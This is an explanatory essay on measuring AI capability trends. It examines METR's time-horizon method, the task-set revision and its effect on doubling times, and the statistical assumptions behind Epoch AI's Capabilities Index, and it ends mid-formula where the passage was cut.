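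METR times skilled professionals on the tasks, usually with about four attempts per task. The people and the models get the same instructions, and the same program scores both. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

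Each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR fits this formula to its successes and failures:

P = σ(β(log h − log t)).

P is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the response curve from item response theory, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR gets difficulty from the human times, so it does not have to infer it from the models' results. It also gives each model its own slope β, whereas the usual formula gives each problem its own.

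When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Solving for the length at which the chance is 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The formula gives the model an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 1.2 hours, a tenth of its 50% horizon, and a 37% chance on a 30-hour task, the longest METR has. A steeper curve would bring the 50% and 80% horizons closer together.

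Time horizons at higher reliability are harder to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line to them. The slope gives the doubling time. On the first version of the task set, TH1, which had 170 tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

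### What the human times add to a score

Shashwat Goel argued in *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, that a model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths are enough to recover METR's trend. The formula shows why. Suppose every model has the same slope β. METR picks the h that makes the observed results most likely, and setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

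Σ wᵢPᵢ(h) = Σ wᵢSᵢ.

Sᵢ is the share of attempts at task i that succeeded, and wᵢ is the task's weight. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of similar tasks, so that large task families don't dominate. The right-hand side is the model's weighted score, and the left-hand side is the score that a model with horizon h should get. The horizon is the value of h at which the two sides are equal, so it depends only on the score and the list of task lengths. When METR lets the slope vary between models, the horizon also depends on whether a model's failures fall on short or long tasks.

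The horizon therefore rescales the score axis. Kwa similarly describes it as a way to turn benchmark performance and human calibration data into an intuitive measure of AI capability. Rescaling is useful because it can correct for problems bunched together in difficulty, which a percentage can't do.

Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 100 all-or-nothing tasks take people between 32 and 64 minutes, and the other 40 are spread evenly over the other doublings from one minute to 1,024. When a model improves from 32-minute tasks to 64-minute tasks, its score rises by 60 percentage points. Any other doubling adds only about 4.4 points. The time horizon doubles in every case, so a plot of it doesn't show the 60-point jump as a breakthrough.

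This correction works only if the time a task takes humans reflects how hard it is for models. If the 60 tasks were all as hard for models as a typical four-hour task, the score would jump later, and METR's formula would place the jump in the wrong range of task lengths.

### How a new mix of tasks changed the trend

If human time were a perfect measure of difficulty, changing the tasks would affect the precision of the horizons but would not systematically change them. METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026 tested this. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

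METR then estimated new horizons for 14 models. The table gives six of them in minutes.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models had shorter time horizons on the new tasks than on the old ones, and newer models had longer ones. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as that of the first GPT-4 version on the old tasks and 61 times as long on the new ones. The change of tasks therefore added more than one doubling to the measured progress between the two models.

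METR also moved its tests to different software, but this explains little of the change. When it ran three models on the new tasks, each model's horizon was nearly the same with the old software as with the new.

Changing the tasks, rather than adding a new model, shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. This raises the horizon's estimated yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, called the faster estimate of AI progress its most relevant news for people who follow AI.

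The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 days to 196.5. Part of the reason is that METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and kept their old horizons. The horizons of the GPT-4 versions, in the middle of the period, fell, while those of the latest models rose. This left the average slope almost the same, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well. The revision therefore affected the evidence for a recent speed-up much more than the long-run rate.

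METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It calls this a natural result of updating the tasks without rigid selection rules. It also considers the new set an improvement, so 131 days may well be the better estimate.

The new doubling time is just inside the old estimate's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the original 170 remained, some in updated form. A change this large from a partial replacement suggests that the selection of tasks matters.

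Kwa says METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in one or two years. He acknowledges that this could bias the selection, although METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models. For example, METR's long tasks could be harder for models than other work of the same length, because METR has less reason to add a long task that models already find easy.

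### How much the longest horizons depend on the analysis

METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that even TH1.1 was nearly saturated. A horizon is easiest to estimate when a model solves nearly all the shorter tasks and fails nearly all the longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the results put no firm upper limit on its horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's confidence interval for that horizon as 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

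In a March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR's Alexander Barry examined how the estimate depends on the analysis. He had just helped explain a mistake in METR's fitting method that made the curves too shallow and raised recent horizons by up to a quarter. The table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon after the fix, under other reasonable analysis choices, and under one deliberately artificial change to the data.

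| Analysis | Horizon in hours |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12.0 |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 |
| Same slope for every model | about 8.4 |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 |
| Public tasks left out | 7.2 |
| Public tasks left out and adjusted for errors | 5.3 |

In the second row, oddly, giving a model more successes lowered its horizon by three hours, because of how the formula treats failures on very easy tasks. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on a task, a single failure counts heavily against that curve. Even a 90% success rate on such tasks therefore makes the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR has no tasks over 30 hours that could pull the far end of the curve back down.

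Changing the failures to successes makes the curve steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubles to just over two hours, while the 50% horizon falls. These figures imply that β rises from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The predicted success rate on a 30-hour task falls from 37% to about 25%, even though the only change was better performance on tasks under 15 minutes.

At this point the 50% horizon does not even rank models reliably, because a model can do better on some tasks and no worse on any other, and still get a shorter horizon. METR found a substantial effect only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the end of the task set. Giving every model the same slope avoids the problem, since the horizon then always rises with the weighted score. The shared slope also predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than any other curve Barry tried.

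Across the reasonable curves, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Other models' horizons generally varied less.

Barry nevertheless considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The roughly 230 tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and they also differ in subject and messiness. There are few tasks of any given length, so the most common kind among them can determine the result. If most of the ten-hour tasks were optimisation problems, for example, a model that was unusually good at optimisation would appear to be good at ten-hour tasks in general.

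Leaving out the 34 public tasks, about 15% of the set, cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks, and from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100% on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks, so the gain was probably real. But a handful of tasks added several hours to the measured horizon.

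### Whether each doubling is an equal step

A straight line on METR's chart means the time horizon is growing exponentially. Whether capability is also growing exponentially depends on how human time relates to difficulty. Lewis argues that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. For example, finding the code of a combination lock by trying every possibility takes ten times as long for each extra digit. If capability were the number of digits a model could handle, a tenfold rise in its time horizon would add only one digit, and exponential growth in the horizon would mean linear growth in capability.

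Other tasks take longer without being much harder. Copying out 100 pages, for example, takes ten times as long as copying out ten. If long tasks were mostly repetitions of short ones, a model could double its horizon several times by becoming slightly more reliable. So there is no general reason to expect each doubling of human time to add the same amount of difficulty, and anyone who assumes it does has to check this for the tasks in question.

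Nguyen and Fithian did this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time, log t. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log t with f(log t), where f can be any smooth curve that never falls as time increases, and fitted one curve for all the models. In a fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, and f gives only the average difficulty for tasks of a given length. This version also allows similar tasks to be unusually hard or easy together.

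It also allows for dependence between repeated attempts at the same task. If the attempts were independent, the basic formula would predict that a model gets the same result on every attempt at about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. A model that fails a task once will probably keep failing it, so eight attempts at one task give much less information than single attempts at eight tasks.

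To compare the curves, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both their versions had lower average errors than the straight line on all 12 measures. The advantage was uncertain for most individual models, and much of it came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

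The flat stretch covers almost four doublings. By Lee's figures, the best models crossed most of it between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 4 minutes, and o1 in December 2024, at 40 minutes. Some of the growth in literal time horizons during those years may therefore have required little progress. A straight line fitted to a bent relationship also shifts when the mix of task lengths changes, which may be part of the reason that TH1.1 moved GPT-4 down and GPT-5 up. (The join between SWAA's very short tasks and HCAST's longer ones could distort the trend in a similar way.)

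METR's published chart is less distorted than this suggests. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's horizons were closer to the ability scores than to their own time horizons.

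This happens because METR's formula uses a model's results on every task, and the relationship between task length and difficulty is close enough to a straight line over the whole range that the flat stretch has little effect on the fit. METR's numbers are therefore better estimates of capability than of the actual task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the models tested, a straight trend on METR's chart corresponds to a nearly steady rise in ability.

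As with any such result, the rise is steady on the scale that makes the response curves logistic. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a set of mathematical programming problems to compare METR's curve with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Under exponential decay, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon. The two curves nevertheless gave similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

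The relationship may not stay straight beyond the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it could flatten again or become steeper after 30 hours, and that checking METR's straight-line formula would not reveal either change.

Several trajectories also fit the data equally well, as Jonas Moss found in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Suppose one forecaster expects the time horizon to double every 131 days, while another expects the next doubling to take 131 days and each later one to take 10% less time than the one before. After three doublings their forecasts differ by only 38 days, far less than the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone. But after 1,310 days the second forecaster's horizon becomes infinite, while the first's has grown about a thousandfold, from 12 hours to roughly six years of full-time work.

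Kwa gives an example of this sensitivity from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model of AI timelines has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### What errors in the human times change

The human times are uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are especially likely to be too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

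Some errors change the horizons but not their growth rate. If every task takes k times as long as METR estimates, every horizon should be k times as long, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without changing slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found this pattern in METR's data, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

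An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. Suppose METR has the right length for one-minute tasks, but ten-hour tasks really take 20 hours, with the error growing smoothly in between. The range then covers about 11% more doublings, so a doubling time of 131 days becomes 118. Such an error could arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

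The tasks' lengths vary by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even a twofold error at one end can't change the long-run slope much. Such an error matters more over short periods. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of the long tasks, few of which it timed with people, it could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. If those people are unusually fast or slow to the same degree on all tasks, the objection undermines statements such as "this model has a 12-hour horizon" but not the doubling time. If the bias differs between short and long tasks, it undermines both. Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic. For example, programs score them automatically, and few penalize mistakes. Adjusting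 the human times would not fix this.

### Longer tasks and other kinds of work

A task that takes a human an hour can be easy for models in one field and very hard in another. Kwa says that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, didn't correlate with a model's success, although price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours. Kwa doesn't know why. Human working time therefore doesn't put all tasks on a common scale of difficulty, and a time horizon means little unless the kind of work is stated.

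In real work, agents' success also varied more with the kind of task than with its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, then, the rate was about 11 percentage points lower for tasks twice as long. The differences between kinds of work were much larger. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

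These figures also show that the pace of progress can depend on the chosen success rate. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups, a logistic curve through OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This 2.6-fold increase amounts to a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from 13 to 16 minutes, because the curve became shallower. Two points per curve are too few to trust the exact numbers, especially for tasks far shorter than two hours, but the two horizons can clearly grow at different rates.

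In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also arrives at an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google's. Horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long, and he concludes that METR-style charts badly overstate what models can do in real work.

Part of the gap may come from measuring difficulty by different people's working times. Naam notes that a specialist might finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whom METR times. If OpenAI and Google judged their tasks by how long their own experts would take, adjusting for this could reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. The rest probably reflects real differences between tidy, automatically scored tasks and everyday research.

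METR updated its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving quickly but becoming harder to measure. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially in the updated results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The January revision changed the post-2023 doubling time by 34 days without adding any models, so a different doubling time on the new tasks would not by itself show that the pace of progress had changed.

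The longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but they probably make the scale depend more on estimated human times, since timing people on such long tasks is expensive.

METR also tested tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the results clearly useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on programming and mathematics by having a program check the models' answers, but this is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. A model may therefore complete many programming tasks that take a person a day, yet fail to design a good evaluation, even if that would also take a person a day. Measuring human times more accurately would not remove this difference.

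## Combining many benchmarks into one index

METR's human times are expensive to collect, and most of its tasks involve software. Epoch AI instead combines existing results from many kinds of benchmark into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores, so it doesn't need to time people. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the result is harder to interpret.

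### Fitting models and benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues described the method in 2025. It uses the logistic formula from item response theory, but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one problem:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Models tested on two benchmarks let us put both on the same scale. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, while model Y scores 88% and 50%. Model Z is newer and has been tested only on the hard benchmark, where it scores 88%. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, X has a capability of 0 and Y has a capability of 2. Their scores on the hard benchmark then imply that it has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, which gives Z a capability of 4.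 Z should therefore score about 98% on the easy benchmark.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a standard optimisation program to adjust them all together, with a small penalty for large values. The fitting usually takes a few seconds.

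The index uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores, or roughly seven per model. The index needs a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, which makes 255 numbers. Two of them had to be chosen, and the other 253 were estimated from the scores.

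Researchers have to choose the scale's zero and unit, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes none of the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of understanding ambiguous pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which put GPT-4 at about 126 in an early version. GPT-5's number is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the first scale and 19% higher on the second, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

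A true zero would be hard to find. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) points out that the level at which a test-taker can solve nothing lies infinitely far down the logistic curve, so nobody can measure a distance from it.

The slopes correct for uneven benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same 60-point rise counts as nearly three times as much progress on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI.

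However, two numbers per benchmark can describe only roughly how hard its problems are and how widely their difficulty varies. If half the problems are very easy and half are very hard, the real response curve has a plateau in the middle. A logistic curve can't have such a plateau, so the index would give models on it inaccurate scores unless results from other benchmarks corrected the error.

### What has changed since 2025

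Epoch AI now fits the same formula with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model's capability. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes that scores vary less as they approach 0% or 100%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have a published ECI.

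Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model's ECI, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values it holds fixed. For example, o1-mini has an ECI of about 137, with an interval from 133 to 138. The intervals account for noisy and missing scores, but not for the possibility that the logistic formula is wrong.

Before fitting, Epoch AI also rescales scores to correct for guessing and for known faults. It treats 43% of the problems in version 1 of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 as faulty and assumes that models never got credit for them. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% would therefore count as about 88%. If the benchmark's slope and difficulty are held fixed, this correction moves the model by the distance between X and Y in the example above. If a model has taken both versions, Epoch AI uses only its score on the second.

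Because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, a new benchmark can change the ECI of an old model that nobody has retested. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar scale to adjust AI prices for quality, limits this by fitting in two stages. It first estimates difficulties and slopes for a set of anchor benchmarks that have results from both before and after July 2024. It then holds those estimates fixed while adding the other benchmarks. This prevents recent benchmarks with few results from changing the part of the scale that connects older models to newer ones, but any error in the anchors stays in the scale.

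### Evidence that the index works

The rankings from Ho and colleagues' method look sensible. The method puts GPT-5 above o3, o3 above o1 and o1 above GPT-4o, and rates FrontierMath's Tier 4 as much harder than a test of simple visual physics. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because these tend to have few high scores, so most of their results lie on the flat part of the curve.

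The sizes of the gaps between models are harder to check against experience. In a version of the fit with older data, GPT-3 has a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, so the second jump is about 1.6 times as large as the first. Many people found the second jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that sparse data on older models make the estimate of the first jump unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, and the scores alone can't show whether the index or users' impressions reflect the sizes of the jumps more accurately.

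One number also predicts scores on individual benchmarks fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.81). Models that score higher on one benchmark also tend to score higher on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and 0.90 between a benchmark and ECI, although the lowest correlation with ECI was 0.46. Part of the 0.90 arises because Epoch AI calculates ECI from those same benchmarks.

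A better test is whether the index predicts something that Ho and colleagues had not used to build it. They took the models for which METR had measured time horizons, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. The line gives

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

so the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. For GPT-5 the formula gives about three hours. METR measured 2.3 hours on its old tasks and 3.6 hours on its new ones.

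Index scores and time horizons both rise with release date, so they would be correlated even if they measured different skills. But scores on single benchmarks also rise with release date, and they predicted horizons less well than the index did. GPQA Diamond alone had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to capture more than the passage of time. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks in the index, so repeating the test on the current version would be less informative.

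Both measures use a logistic formula, and METR's treats the logarithm of the time horizon as the capability. If they track the same ability, their relationship should be roughly a straight line, whatever the right scale for that ability is. The straight line between them therefore does not show that equal steps on either measure are equal gains in ability.

Ho and colleagues also used simulations to test whether their method could detect a sudden speed-up. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily until a certain date and then two, four or eight times as fast, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. They generated scores for each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, added noise, and estimated the models' capabilities from the scores. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half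 the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

When the simulation contained no speed-up, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in the worst conditions. At the average rate, if real speed-ups were as likely as not and the method always caught them, about 72% of its detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible speed-ups for further investigation.

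The simulations also leave out the main difficulty, because they assume that models differ on a single scale of capability and that benchmark makers don't respond to the speed-up by writing different kinds of problems. The simulations show that the method can recover a change of pace when its assumptions are true, and that it often finds one by chance.

### How the link function sets the intervals

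Lewis's main objection to ECI is that its equal intervals come from the link function, the formula that converts a gap between capability and difficulty into a score. He compares this to IQ, where test makers convert people's ranks into scores that follow a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 therefore equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition, not because anyone has discovered that the two steps are the same amount of intelligence.

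Under the logistic link, capability rises with the logarithm of the odds of success. A model that improves from 95% to 99% on a benchmark raises its odds from 19:1 to 99:1, a 5.2-fold increase. A model that improves from 50% to 84% also raises its odds 5.2-fold, from 1:1 to 5.2:1. On ECI, a gain of 4 points near the top of a benchmark therefore counts as the same amount of progress as a gain of 34 points in the middle.

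Other links give different results. The normal-curve link uses the bell curve instead of the logistic function, and a linear link counts every point of score as the same amount of progress. The table shows how much progress each link assigns to one rise in score relative to another.

| Link function | 95% to 99%, compared with 50% to 84% | 65% to 80%, compared with 50% to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Equal | 1.24 times as much |
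| Normal curve | About two thirds as much | 1.18 times as much |
| Linear | About an eighth as much | Equal |

The choice has little effect on gains in the middle of a benchmark's score range, but it can change the size of a gain near the top by a factor of eight.

The data do not show clearly which link is right. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic link with a clipped linear one, in which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stops. When they predicted scores left out of the fit, R² was 0.8641 for the logistic link and 0.8683 for the clipped linear link, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points with either. On the full data, the logistic link did slightly better by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit.

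Their reason for choosing the logistic link doesn't settle the question either. They assumed that scores rise roughly linearly with capability unless a benchmark is much too easy or too hard, and used the logistic curve as a smooth version of that line. This supports the middle of the curve, where the links agree anyway, but gives no particular reason to think that going from 95% to 99% takes as much progress as going from 50% to 84%.

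The choice of link affects the overall rise in ECI much less than the table might suggest. As models approach the top of one benchmark, they reach the middle of a harder one, so the index can measure most of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from mid-range scores. Lewis agrees that switching links would probably change some small gaps but leave the broad trend much the same. He points out that replacing each model's ECI with its rank, which discards the sizes of the gaps between models, gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with the originals.

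That correlation shows that the general picture is stable, but it is weak evidence about changes of pace. A quantity that rises steadily from zero also has a correlation of 0.97 with one that rises as the square of time over the same period, even though only the second speeds up. Ho and colleagues report how well each link predicts scores, but not how the estimated pace of progress differs between them.

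The choice of link affects the gaps between the newest models most, possibly because there are few harder benchmarks on which those models get middling scores. The current fitting method probably adds to this effect. It assumes less noise near 0% and 100%, so it gives scores there more influence than the 2025 method did, and those are the scores on which the links differ.

### Why every benchmark needs the same curve shape

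Choosing a link also means assuming that every benchmark has the same curve shape. Epoch AI can shift a benchmark's logistic curve by changing the difficulty and stretch it by changing the slope, but the curve for chess puzzles must otherwise match the curve for science questions. Lewis sees no reason why they should match, and thinks this assumption is more doubtful than the choice of a logistic curve.

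In the earlier example, model Z's estimated capability depends on this assumption. The scores of X and Y show that the hard benchmark's curve passes through 12% at a capability of 0 and 50% at a capability of 2, but the estimate that it reaches 88% at a capability of 4 comes only from assuming a logistic shape. If the benchmark's hardest problems were more spread out in difficulty than the rest, the curve would rise more slowly after 50%, and Z might need a capability of 6 to score 88%. The step from Y to Z would then be twice as large as the step from X to Y, although all the scores are the same. Finding out which estimate is right would require testing Y and Z on another benchmark with a known curve.

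Results on two overlapping benchmarks, A and B, can contradict the assumption. If both have logistic curves, solving the formula for C and substituting gives

logit(score on B) = (α_B/α_A) × logit(score on A) + α_B(D_A − D_B),

where the logit of a score is the logarithm of its odds. Plotting models' logits on one benchmark against their logits on the other should therefore give a straight line. A clear bend would mean that at least one of the curves is not logistic. With about seven scores per model and typical errors of 10 points, however, many pairs of benchmarks have too few models in common to show anything but a large bend. Lewis thinks that some of Epoch AI's plots of score against ECI look more S-shaped than others, but that the data are too sparse to identify the true curves.

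Without an assumption about the shape of the response curves, scores determine only the order of the models, not the intervals between them. Mokken scaling, described in the review *Item Response Theory* (2021), lets a problem's response curve have any shape, as long as it never falls as ability rises. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) explains why the intervals are lost. Replacing every capability C with λ = G(C), where G is any function that always rises, and adjusting every response curve to match leaves all the predicted scores the same.

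For example, let λ be e raised to the power C, and let δ be e raised to the power D. ECI's formula then becomes

score = λ^α / (λ^α + δ^α).

The model written in terms of λ is as simple as the original and fits every score equally well. But if C rises by one unit a year, λ becomes 2.7 times as large every year. The same results can therefore show either linear or exponential growth, depending on whether we plot C or λ. Even if every benchmark passed the straight-line test, we would still have to choose between the two scales.

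A scale that only ranks models can still help find faulty problems. Hardy and colleagues do this with methods related to Mokken's. They measure how well a rising curve can predict the results on one problem from the results on another, which can reveal a wrong answer key even if we don't know how far apart the models are.

### The Rasch model

Another response is to make stronger assumptions. The Rasch model uses the logistic formula with the same slope for every problem, so if one model is 1 unit more capable than another, its odds of success are 2.7 times as high, whether the problem is easy or hard.

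Under the Rasch model, equal steps in capability multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, which gives the interval a definite meaning. ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

Real problems differ in slope, so a benchmark maker would have to discard many of them to get a set that fits. The remaining problems might also cover a narrower range of skills. Even with a perfect set, the scale would measure only the odds of answering those problems correctly, so Lewis's gap between the test and what people care about would remain.

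*Messier* (2026) collects AI agents' results on individual tasks from many benchmarks and fits a Rasch model to them, which gives every task the same slope. It ranks the 74 models it shares with ECI in a similar order, so the order doesn't depend much on whether slopes can vary. The comparison uses only ranks because the two sets of benchmarks differ, so it doesn't test the gaps between models.

### What Epoch AI says the numbers mean

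Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims less for ECI than its charts might suggest. It says that the scale is arbitrary, that individual values mean nothing by themselves, and that other things people care about may not rise linearly with ECI. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

These statements are compatible with Lewis's criticism. But Epoch AI also says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, and that a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. Both claims require an interval scale. If the logistic formula holds, a 10-point rise multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor at both levels. The fit does not test whether the two rises are equally impressive, which is a separate judgement.

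A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is really linear, ECI is much more likely to show a straight line than the logarithm of METR's time horizon, because it uses more data from more varied tests. Varied data make it less likely that one unusual group of tasks will bend the trend, but they don't help to choose between C and λ, since both fit any amount of data equally well.

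### Whether distortions cancel out

Although she says she is unsure, Lizka Vaintrob is sceptical that the different distortions in individual benchmarks cancel out when ECI combines enough of them. She expects systematic biases in which benchmarks people create, and suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might be worth only about three independent pieces of evidence.

A standard formula shows how little the benchmarks need to have in common for that to be true. If the errors of n benchmarks are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

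n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

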